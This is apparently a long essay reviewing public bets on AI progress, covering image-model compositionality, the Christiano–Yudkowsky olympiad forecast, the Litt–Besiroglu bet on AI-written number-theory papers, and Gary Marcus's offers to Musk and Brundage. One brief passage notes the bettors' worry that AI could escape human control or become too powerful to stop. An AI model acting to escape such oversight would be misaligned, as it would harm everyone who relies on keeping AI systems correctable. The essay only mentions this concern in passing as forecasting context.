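Vitor conceded in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, writing that he had been too pessimistic, "but not by a lot", that the examples had been a bit too easy, and that he would have won a two-year bet. He still thought compositionality was one of the main weaknesses of current AI. His example was a request for Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude explained its changes well but returned a script that was about half as long and didn't run. It had not followed the simple requirement to keep everything else the same.

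Vitor was more upset about how Alexander had treated him. In 2022 he had woken up to hundreds of comments discussing a bet that was apparently over, though no one had asked him. Alexander then withdrew the claim that it was over and apologized to several well-known people, but not to Vitor. Vitor had also never agreed that robots could stand in for humans. He felt like "a prop" for producing blog posts. Alexander accepted all this in his open thread and apologized for forgetting that he had bet against "a real person who deserved to be consulted".

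Little money was at stake, but one bettor had a large audience while the other was known only by a username. The terms let the better-known man choose the model and announce the result. But they also provided a neutral judge, and a message to Branwen in September 2022 would have avoided most of the trouble.

### Marcus's prediction and the models of 2026

Marcus ended his reply to Alexander by predicting that clear counterexamples "will still be easy to find at the end of 2027". He offered to bet on it, as he had on other AI milestones, but Alexander does not appear to have accepted.

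Individual counterexamples have often been short-lived. According to *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), ChatGPT put a bridge on a violin in all three attempts in November 2024, despite a request to leave it off. By July 2025 it left the bridge off. In 2022 Marcus used the difference between an astronaut riding a horse and a horse riding an astronaut as an example. Willison (2026) posted a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle.

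Some image models can now handle longer lists of relations between objects too. One prompt in *GenOlympiad* (2026), harder than any in the bet, specifies exactly eight objects, including an eraser inside a bowl, a phone leaning against a bottle and a bottle behind a book. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 got everything right, while a competitor, Seedream, failed.

But other failures are still easy to produce. *LogicVal* (2026) tested models on prompts built from logical rules. The hardest rule requires every object in a certain position to have a certain property. A made-up example is that every ball next to a cube must be red. GPT-Image-2 scored 0 out of 1 on this rule and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 0.2, although Gemini got perfect scores on most of the simpler rules. GPT-Image-2 also scored only 0.2 on drawing two groups of equal size, while Gemini scored 1. The scores seem to be based on few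 images per rule, but scores of 0 and 0.2 are hard to attribute to chance.

Ordinary descriptions also produce errors. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) tested four models with a prompt for a stone monument with a name, dates and a quotation. Only Gemini was perfect. One of the others engraved the right name and dates on the pedestal instead of the floor, and another replaced the dates with an unrelated number. On a different prompt, two of the models that had failed were perfect and Gemini lost a little credit. It is therefore easier to find a prompt that one particular model fails than one that they all fail.

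Image generators still make mistakes on Marcus's favorite test, labeling the parts of an object. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"* (April 2026), he reported that a bicycle diagram looked impressive but labeled the rear brake as the seat stay and the large rear gear as the brake, while the label for a spoke pointed at empty space. In August 2026, Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* discussed a badly labeled map, taken from a presentation, that carried a watermark from OpenAI's tools. These mistakes don't require an elaborate prompt, so they fit "easy to find" better than the logic puzzles do.

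Researchers mostly agree with Marcus that the problem isn't solved. Li et al. (2026), in *Easier Painting than Thinking*, tested 38 models on 1,080 prompts and found that their ability to compose complex scenes was still limited. Weak models can fail where the best succeed, so this overall result may not describe the best ones. But in November 2026, *Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* still listed missing objects, wrong attributes, wrong counts and wrong spatial relations as failures of strong image generators.

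There is less agreement about whether the failures are permanent. In *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026) argue, much as Vitor did, that scaling cannot produce genuine compositionality. One of their reasons is that training data rarely include descriptions of what a picture does not contain. But in *LogicVal*, GPT-Image-2 scored 1.0 on the negative version of one two-attribute rule and 0.4 on the positive version, so a lack of negative captions can't fully explain the failures.

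With about 13 months left, Marcus's prediction looks likely to come true. None of these tests covers OpenAI's newer model, described in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), but it would have to be extremely reliable to prove him wrong. Even if it failed only 5% of new prompts, someone who tried 50 would have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure.

That also makes the prediction a poor one to bet against unless the bettors first agree on what "easy" means. They could ask strangers to write 100 prompts, keep the prompts private until the test, and count how many pictures a model gets right on the first attempt. An illustrator could draw a sample of the same prompts for comparison, since nobody knows how often a person in a hurry would miss a detail such as the bell on the llama's tail.

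## Bets on mathematics, 2021–2026

Bets on mathematics ought to be easier to settle than bets on images, where Surge AI's raters could disagree about a llama's bell in the same picture. Mathematicians rarely disagree for long about whether a proof is correct, and computers can now check many proofs line by line. The bettors still have to agree on which problems count, how much help the machine can have and how good its work must be.

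### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky compared forecasts of whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. The olympiad is an annual contest in which high-school students have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and about one contestant in 12 wins a gold medal.

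Christiano and Yudkowsky both worry that AI could escape human control, but their olympiad bet reflected a larger disagreement about what the years before that would look like. Christiano expects fairly smooth progress. He thinks weaker AI would transform the economy over several years before stronger AI could do it in one, so people would see the danger growing and have some time to respond. Yudkowsky thinks progress could be abrupt, and that the world might look quite normal until shortly before AI becomes too powerful to stop.

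The two views are hard to bet on because they differ most about the final few years. As one economic test, Christiano gave a 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would clearly cause the economy to grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying. They also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too. They found no clean disagreement that would resolve "before the end of days", as Christiano put it.

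Yudkowsky and Christiano could at least compare their forecasts for Olympiad gold. AI was nowhere near it in 2021, so winning within four years would be a jump above the trend. Someone who expects smooth progress should think such a jump unlikely, while someone who expects uneven progress has less reason to rule it out. The result would only loosely test their broader views, because AI could improve suddenly at contest problems while changing the economy gradually. Yudkowsky also stressed that he had already named several other events that would count in Christiano's favor.

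### Gold and the hardest problem

Christiano raised his probability a lot after looking up old questions and medal thresholds, because he realized that a medal was a noisy measure of what he cared about. In some years, solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. Some geometry problems and inequalities can be solved by mechanical calculation, and AI would have four attempts, from 2022 to 2025. He was more confident that AI would struggle with the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve it in any of those years.

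One reader, a former silver medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought the gap between those two probabilities should be much wider. He argued that on the 2015 olympiad, for example, a specialized program might score 35 of the 42 points without being remotely able to solve the sixth problem, which was in combinatorics. In 2025, AI systems scored 35 points and failed on the sixth problem, also in combinatorics, but they were general language models, not the specialized program he had in mind.

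### One bit of credit

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money. In early 2022 Christiano restated both forecasts, invited Yudkowsky to revise his, and proposed to settle up in "epistemic credit", meaning how seriously other people should take each of them. If an AI won a gold medal, Yudkowsky would be one bit ahead by the log score, so an onlooker who had trusted them equally would give him twice Christiano's weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would be ahead by about an eighth of a bit and get about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's weight.

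A reader converted this into an ordinary bet. If each man starts with 1,000 points of credibility, Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky 37. Christiano ends with 667 points and Yudkowsky with 1,333 if there is a gold medal, and Christiano ends with 1,037 and Yudkowsky with 963 if there isn't.

Another reader thought doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much, since neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested a factor closer to 1.05. Christiano agreed that it was reasonable not to update much. He was also uneasy because he seemed to hold the more unusual view. A commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability even higher than 16%, in which case beating Christiano would be little evidence for Yudkowsky's particular picture of the future.

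Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could earn more credit by naming a higher probability, but Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. If he had said 50%, he would have gained 2.6 bits from a gold medal and lost 0.9 bits without one.

A LessWrong user separately offered a $500 bet on olympiad gold, for anyone who preferred money to credit.

### Five problems out of six

The two forecasts had slightly different deadlines. Christiano's was about an AI built before one of the four olympiads that could win gold at it under the conditions of the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for machines. Those conditions included time limits and required the AI's makers to publish it before the olympiad began. Yudkowsky didn't want his forecast to fail because a company kept its model secret, so he predicted only that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. An AI finished in autumn 2025 and tested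 on old problems could have satisfied his forecast but not Christiano's.

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved the same five of that year's six problems, just enough for gold. One reader thought OpenAI's announcement came close to winning the bet for Yudkowsky but didn't yet meet its standards. Another thought it met the "end of 2025" wording. A strict judge could have denied Yudkowsky the win under the Grand Challenge's rules, because neither company had released its model. But Yudkowsky still earned his bit, because the disagreement had been about what AI could do.

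Christiano's other forecast held up better, since no AI solved the sixth problem in 2025. AlphaProof, a specialized system from Google, had solved a hard problem at the 2024 olympiad, but it took up to three days on some answers. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal without the hardest problem would shift his view in the same direction, but less.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medal revealed little about progress, because of bad luck with the questions. Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the unsolved one at 50, a level he calls "brutal". Only one other olympiad since 2000 had so many problems rated 25 or below. Earlier systems had already solved harder problems than those five. A Google model had solved one rated 30 from the American olympiad by May 2025, and AlphaProof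 had solved one rated 40. The new models could therefore show only that their ability was somewhere between "medium" and "brutal", which people already knew.

Epoch AI saw some progress in reliability. Each company's model had to submit a single answer to each problem. All five proofs were in a format that software couldn't check, and none had logical gaps.

This argument is convincing about the spring and summer of 2025, but it is a much weaker excuse for Christiano's 8% forecast. He made it in 2021, and nearly all the progress that made the gold medal unsurprising in July 2025 came later. If the medal was no surprise by then, progress had outpaced his expectations well before the contest. The easy exam also matters, because with two hard problems, as in most years, the same models might have missed gold. An onlooker would then have reached the opposite verdict on the two views of the future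 because of a committee's choice of questions.

### Litt against Besiroglu

In March 2025 Daniel Litt, who works on algebraic geometry and number theory at the University of Toronto, made a bet about whether AI could do original research, rather than solve olympiad problems that people have already solved. He had been making fun of AI hype on X, and in the discussion that followed he said that models would probably be doing high-quality research within a couple of decades. Besiroglu, who in 2022 had bet on slower progress, thought it would take less time and proposed a bet.

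Besiroglu staked $250 against Litt's $750, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. Besiroglu's break-even probability was therefore 25%, and Litt needed to be at least 75% sure that AI would fall short. Litt sounded surer than that during the negotiations, when he wrote that AI would quite likely be involved in such a paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own. If he was 90% sure, his expected profit was (0.9 × $250) − (0.1 × $750), or $150.

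Litt and Besiroglu have published somewhat different versions of the terms of their bet. Litt's version is in his February 2026 essay *Mathematics in the Library of Babel*, which Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes. Besiroglu's is in his 2025 Manifold market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, which let other people trade on the outcome.

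| Term | Litt's version | Besiroglu's version |
|---|---|---|
| Field | Not specified | Number theory |
| Standard | The best few papers published in 2025 | Papers in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 |
| Cost | Comparable to that of human experts | Up to $100,000 per paper for running the AI, with no inflation adjustment |
| Autonomy | The AI works autonomously | The same, with no detailed guidance on the mathematics |
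| Deadline | 2030 | March 2030 |
| Judge | Litt | Litt |

The *Annals*, one of the most prestigious journals in mathematics, publishes about 40 papers a year by one Manifold trader's estimate, so "the best few papers" of a year is a higher standard than a typical *Annals* paper. The difference in cost is smaller than it looks. Litt explained on Manifold that $100,000 was a rough estimate of the cost of a top mathematician's time to produce one *Annals* paper. By August 2026 he was describing the bet in terms of number theory and the *Annals*, as Besiroglu had, so the differences were probably due to loose wording rather than a real dispute.

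Litt's other comments on Manifold matter more than the table. He said the AI's success had to be repeatable, because the bet was meant to show whether the best models had an "absolute advantage" over top mathematicians at research. But if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own before 2030, he thought traders should expect the market to resolve in Besiroglu's favor. He wasn't sure how to judge the bet if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. In unclear cases, he intended to lean toward giving Besiroglu the win.

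That last promise partly fixes the bet's obvious problem, which is that Litt judges it himself. Caplan has similar power over his exam bet with Barnett, but Barnett can appeal to another economist. Besiroglu had to rely on Litt's honesty and on the embarrassment an unfair ruling would cause Litt among his colleagues.

Some traders were very skeptical. One put the chance in single digits, because the models he used kept making serious mistakes and a paper of 25 pages or more would need a long chain of unusual steps with no errors. Another worried that AI companies, with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, might claim an autonomous result after giving the model a lot of human help in the background. A third argued that a win for Besiroglu would practically mean that an intelligence explosion was underway, because a company that could match a year's output of the *Annals* for $4 million,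 at $100,000 a paper, would then spend far more on having AI improve itself.

By April 2026 the market had 293 traders and stood at 63%. At that probability, Besiroglu's side of the bet had an expected profit of about $380 on a $250 stake.

### Litt changes his mind

Litt did not concede after the olympiad gold in July 2025. He noted that contestants have about an hour and a half for each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed the remaining obstacles, including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data (quoted in Willison, 2025). According to the newsletter writer Alberto Romero, Litt still put the models at about the level of contest problems in January 2026.

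A month later he expected to lose the bet. In the Babel essay he wrote that he had slowly shortened his timelines over the previous year but had also misjudged existing models. He thought the mistake showed more in the tone of his comments than in their content, which had mostly been cautious. His admission is useful to anyone who reads skeptics, because cautious statements can still leave readers with the wrong impression.

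He still had doubts about the models' originality. He asked whether a language model could invent a concept like the scheme, which is basic to modern geometry, or ask the right question, or make an argument that wasn't routine for the right expert. He also asked whether he or his readers could invent such a concept, and noted that a model could be useful without doing so. He saw no mystical part of mathematics that models could never reach.

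Litt's original 3:1 bet made sense only if he thought Besiroglu had at most a 25% chance of winning. Eleven months later Litt expected to lose, which implies he put that chance above 50%. The odds he gave AI had therefore at least tripled, even before the results that made headlines.

Litt was also still wary of what AI companies said. In *Integrating AI tools into day-to-day mathematical work*, he listed "higher-quality autonomous work" as arguably starting to appear, and complained that the models' abilities were hard to evaluate because of bad incentives and uncertainty about how autonomously the models worked.

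### The results of summer 2026 and the concession

The first headline result came in May 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs in a set of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and the model found arrangements with more such pairs than mathematicians had thought possible. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal that summer and then announced that he was joining OpenAI, said in The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession* (2026) that he would have accepted the result into any journal "without hesitation". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals*, the bet's own standard, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026).

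In July, Roytburg (2026) reported in *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* on Claude's work on the Jacobian conjecture, a question about when polynomial formulas can be reversed. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten more results, including the first example of a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate.

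Litt conceded within days, less than 18 months after making the bet and with more than three years left. He told Be Giant that "it still has not happened" but that he expected it would very soon. No AI paper had appeared in the *Annals*. Barnett had also conceded early, in 2023, before any model had met his terms. Both were convinced more by the trend than by any one result.

Litt said he had been wrong about the speed of progress and had expected AI to do mathematics in a more human way. He had imagined that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, which he now called "definitely not true". The models' best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do. In 2025 he had noticed that the models had comprehensive knowledge but weren't doing good research, and concluded that they lacked some necessary abilities. Some of those abilities turned out to be easier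 to acquire than he had thought, and others weren't necessary because the models could compensate with skills that were already superhuman.

The second mistake affects how much the concession proves. He had hoped the bet would show whether models had overtaken top mathematicians in general, and by his own account they hadn't. He lost because a machine can produce some first-rate papers before it can do everything top mathematicians do, much as Chess 4.7 could calculate tactics before any program could plan.

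In the weeks after conceding, Litt wrote more about what the results would do to his profession than about the bet. In *The End of Mathematics* (2026), he said that some of the autonomous results had a "last mile" flavor, meaning that the AI finished a problem after deep recent work by people. The non-sofic group fits this description, since according to The Washington Post it bridged the gap between two papers that Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom published in 2016 and 2019. Litt also described three groups finding very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and colleagues who no longer wanted to discuss unfinished work in case someone's model completed it first.

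By September, Litt no longer doubted that AI systems could work autonomously. In *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he wrote that they were "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that existing systems could produce fairly high-quality results for a few dollars each. He thought they were arguably still worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining, but he advised mathematicians not to retreat into those areas because the models were improving faster than universities could adapt.

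### Would the later results have won the bet?

The concession settled the bet but left open whether AI had met the terms. Two later sets of results come closer to meeting them than anything Litt had seen in early August.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and several of the most important are in number theory. One concerns the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics at that time. The zeta function equals zero at certain points, whose positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The interesting zeros all lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the hypothesis is that they lie exactly on its center line, at 1/2. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrow sliver of the strip that tapers away. OpenAI's model proved that there are none beyond 7/8 and, by symmetry, none below 1/8, which rules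 out a quarter of the strip.

This means the number of primes below *x* can differ from the predicted number by at most roughly *x* to the power 7/8. For *x* equal to 10¹⁶, the maximum error is about 10¹⁴, compared with about 10⁸ under the full hypothesis.

Another paper is about whether any general method can tell if an equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists for whole-number solutions. The model proved that none exists for fractions either.

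The quality of the best papers isn't in serious doubt. Alex Kontorovich said in The New York Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) that if a human had done this, "it would be an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked." Leech, Fraser and Grietzer judged in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that at least three of the results were at that level. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others, but 42% of the results came with complete computer-checkable proofs, including the one about the zeta function.

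Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported OpenAI's claim that almost all the results came from one agent given one prompt. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so the trader who worried about hidden human help would not be fully reassured. But he has less reason to worry now than in 2025. Litt noted in August that an OpenAI model replicated Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after Anthropic's Levent Alpöge posted it, and that Anthropic replicated many of OpenAI's results. Knowing that a problem can be solved gives a model an advantage, but competitors would have had more trouble repeating the original results if those had depended on secret human insight.

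Besiroglu's terms exclude only detailed guidance relevant to the research, so encouragement seems to be allowed. In July the entrepreneur Dmitry Rybin got ChatGPT to refute a hypothesis about network flows by asking it to "do a breakthrough" and prodding it each time it failed. His prompts contained no mathematics. Neither version of the terms makes clear whether people can choose the problem. OpenAI selected about 4,000 open questions for its model, whereas a human author usually has to find one that is both important and within reach, which is a large part of the skill.

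Whether the bet's cost clause was met depends on how one counts failures. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that each October result took $100 to $1,000 of computing, far below the $100,000 limit. But the model solved only 372 of 4,000 problems. If failures cost as much as successes, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. To stay within $100,000 per paper, the release would have to include between four and 40 papers of *Annals* quality. This is plausible, since it covered 90 of the 500 problems on one AI-compiled list of the most important in mathematics. The zeta-function paper probably cost much more than the others, and OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure.

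OpenAI said the August results each cost under $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) pointed out, did not say how many attempts failed. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the whole search was cheap or only the successful attempt was.

The October release would probably have won Besiroglu the bet, at least by his version of the terms. Conceding early cost Litt very little, since he would most likely have had to pay two months later anyway.

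### The Riemann hypothesis

On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In May 2025 Litt had given such a proof as an example of an achievement that could settle the bet without being repeated. But it is a less clear test of the bet's other clauses than the October papers are.

Williams (2026) wrote in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge, a mathematician, was "working with Claude". Litt's exception was for an AI that solved the problem autonomously. An earlier attempt at Anthropic had involved little human mathematics. An employee asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and repeatedly told it to keep going, and it eventually found a new result on a related problem. That attempt doesn't show how much Alpöge contributed to the full proof, so a judge would have to ask him.

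It also isn't clear that the proof counts as a paper. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed within a day that the steps were valid. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is too long for a journal to print or a referee to read.

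Besiroglu's terms require papers, and a paper's quality depends partly on how well it explains its result. Melanie Matchett Wood, a Harvard mathematician who helped write a human version of the unit-distance proof, told The Washington Post that models explain the easy parts at length and hurry through the hard ones. But it would be perverse to rule that an AI had proved the most famous conjecture in mathematics but had not matched a typical *Annals* paper because its prose was bad. Litt had promised to favor Besiroglu in unclear cases, which would presumably have settled the question.

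### Steps or a jump

The pace of these results is also new evidence in Christiano and Yudkowsky's 2021 debate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came exactly six months after the unit-distance result, and nearly everyone was surprised. Williams reported that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem, whether Riemann or one of the others, would be solved by AI or anyone else by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of Riemann might come in 2050.

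Yudkowsky took the proof as a serious warning. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026), he wrote that the methods should carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. He also noted that AI's earlier results might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for machines, but people had been naming the Riemann hypothesis in advance for decades. That is also the main advantage of a bet, which fixes the test before anyone knows what will be easy for machines.

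Though surprising, the unit-distance result, the ten results of August, the partial result on the zeta function and the full proof form a fairly regular series of steps rather than a single jump, even if each step was large and took only weeks. Christiano could say that this is what smooth but very fast progress looks like. He would have more trouble defending his estimate of the speed, since he had given AI less than an 8% chance of winning olympiad gold by 2025, and the Riemann hypothesis was proved the following year.

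Results in mathematics also can't show whether these abilities will spread to the rest of the economy, which was the larger part of the disagreement. Williams suggested that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

### Szegedy and Marcus

Christian Szegedy, a computer scientist who has long worked on getting machines to prove theorems, made a bet with Marcus in October 2022. He brought it up again in October 2026, the month of OpenAI's release. Its terms remain unconfirmed, including the stakes, the deadline and exactly what a machine had to do.

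This bet therefore shouldn't count as a win for either man. Small differences in wording could still decide it, despite AI's results in mathematics in 2026. For example, a machine that proves new theorems might not satisfy a bet about translating textbook proofs into code that a computer can check, a task that Marcus included in a later bet.

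## Gary Marcus's offers to Elon Musk and the ten-task bet, 2022–2027

In May 2022, Gary Marcus offered to bet Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Musk had just told Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, that it most likely would. The bet listed five tasks, including turning written proofs into code that a computer can check. Musk didn't reply, and he also ignored larger offers from Marcus in 2024 and 2026. In December 2024, Marcus reused many of the same tasks in a bet with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. That bet runs until the end of 2027.

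### Five tasks by 2029

Because AGI is a vague term, Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replaced it with five tests. He adapted them from a list that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had just written for someone working with Metaculus. Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these things in 2029:

- Watch a movie and explain who the characters are, what they want and why they are in conflict
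- Read a novel and answer the same kinds of questions, going beyond the literal text
- Work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language
- Convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus mainly argued that AI systems learned from huge amounts of data, so they did well in common situations and badly in unusual ones, where people can reason from very little. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla driving itself to its owner had hit a $3 million jet parked at a mostly empty airport. He thought seven years might be too short to invent the missing techniques and turn them into products.

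The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched Marcus's stake, others joined, and within days the pool reached $500,000. Kelly offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) acknowledged that the sum was "chump change" for Musk, but said he should either accept the bet or admit that his forecasts were hunches.

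Marcus and his backers may have been lucky that Musk ignored them. Alexander pointed out on his blog at the time that Metaculus forecasters favored Musk's side, so anyone with a spare $500,000 could expect to profit by taking it (quoted in Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*). In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 97% chance that AI would do at least three of the five tasks before 2030, which would have been enough for Musk to win even if no robot could cook.

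In June 2024 Marcus added the condition that a single system must do all three tasks. This is a fair reading of "general", but it also makes the test harder. Marcus would have needed Musk's consent to add it if Musk had taken the bet in 2022, but nobody had accepted.

### "Smarter than any one human"

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not. In another open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus announced that the investor Damion Hankejh had raised the offer to $10 million. *The Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer either.

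A few days later Marcus wrote that he wouldn't have taken Musk's side. He understood the claim to mean that AI would do any intellectual work that any human can do. On that reading, he needed to find only one thing that the best humans could do and AI couldn't, and he thought there might be millions. Musk's side needed AI to succeed at everything, whereas Marcus's 2022 offer had required three successes out of five.

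Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believed. "My guess" and "probably" suggest he put the probability above 50%, which should have made an even bet attractive, but the money meant almost nothing to him, and Marcus's interpretation was stricter than the one Musk may have had in mind. Accepting would also have given a critic publicity and invited more challenges.

An offer that the other person is likely to ignore is also weaker evidence of the offerer's confidence than a bet would be. A prediction market set up by one of Marcus's readers put the chance that Musk would not accept at 93%, and Marcus agreed, so he was unlikely to have to come up with the $1 million.

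Both offers did draw attention to Musk's dates, so it is easy to see what became of them.

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | By when |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | AGI | 2029 |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | About the end of 2025 |
| 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | The end of 2026, "for sure" |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | The end of 2027 |

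Marcus would have won the 2024 bet. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly series that grades old forecasts, marked Musk's claim "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to evaluate. Musk sounded less sure in September 2025, about three months before his deadline, when TechRadar's *Elon Musk thinks Grok 5 might actually reach AGI* quoted him giving his company's next model "a chance" of reaching AGI.

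Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, responded to the August 2026 forecast by saying Musk had just pushed the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus had offered another $1 million bet and again heard nothing. The two forecasts differ slightly, since the newer one leaves out physical work, but Musk's date was about 20 months away in April 2024 and still 16 months away in August 2026. His longer-term forecast has moved too. In 2024 he expected AI to exceed all humans combined in five years, and Bersin, in *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, quotes him telling *The Economist* in 2026 that this might take "around five years".

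Musk's 2029 date for AGI hasn't arrived yet. If the Metaculus forecasters are right about the five tasks, he would have won the 2022 bet and lost the 2024 one.

### The bet with Brundage

Brundage had worked at OpenAI for six years, most recently as its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. He thinks progress will be very fast by default, though he isn't sure that this is desirable. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, announced that Brundage would win if AI could do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

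1. Watch a new mainstream movie, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, summarize it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' motives
2. Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions about its plot and characters
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, as long and as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious fabrications
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it
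5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description or a conversation with a non-expert, without just gluing existing libraries together
7. Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and nonfiction, with little or no human involvement
8. Write Oscar-caliber screenplays, with the same limit on human involvement
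9. Make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", again with little or no human involvement
10. Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage the first four tasks. They put tasks 5 and 6 at the level of human experts and the last four at the limits of the most proficient humans. Most of the tasks came from Marcus's offers to Musk. Marcus and Brundage left out cooking, driving and other physical tasks because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics and neither man wanted the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

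A task counts if AI could do it by the deadline at modest cost, even if nobody has tried. The suggested limit for each task is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Counting untried tasks avoids the problem Barnett ran into with his benchmarks, where a lab might have a good enough model but no reason to publish the score. However, the judges may have to decide whether AI could have written a great novel when nobody had tried to produce one.

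The ceiling presumably covers using a model, not training it, since *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop. Tasks 7 to 9 also require "little or no human involvement", so the ten person-weeks are probably for setting up the system, not for helping with the plot.

Ten completely separate systems wouldn't count, but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree because, Marcus and Brundage reasoned, nobody expects a person to write a great screenplay without ever having seen a movie. The judges, whom both men must agree on, can decide how general the systems are, and they may consult anyone they like and take months to do so.

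A reader asked how a machine should handle a movie that leaves people arguing about what happened. Marcus, who won't judge the bet, replied in the comments on his post with Brundage that he would accept "hard to say" followed by the considerations on each side.

### Ten to one

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one Brundage chooses. Brundage therefore breaks even, on average, if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, and Marcus breaks even at about 9%.

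According to a later note in the announcement, the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, and readers should not infer Marcus's beliefs from them. This is right, because Marcus could have accepted these terms whether he put his chance of winning at 9% or at 99%.

Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so only the choice of charities is at stake. Suppose each thinks a dollar does half as much good at the other's charity as at his own. Brundage then stands to lose the equivalent of $10,000 or gain the equivalent of $1,000. The ratio is still 10:1, so his break-even probability doesn't change, but he has less reason to care about it, and his reputation probably matters more to him than which charity gets the money.

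A 91% chance of at least eight successes is hard to reach. If the ten tasks were independent and equally likely, Brundage would need about an 89% chance on each. They clearly aren't equally likely, and the hardest ones matter because even if AI does all six of the ordinary and expert tasks, it must also do two of the last four to reach eight.

| Tasks that AI is certain to do | What Brundage still needs | Chance needed on each remaining task |
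|---|---|---|
| None | Eight of ten | 89% |
| 1 to 6 | Two of the last four | 69% |
| 1 to 6 and 10 | One of tasks 7, 8 and 9 | 55% |

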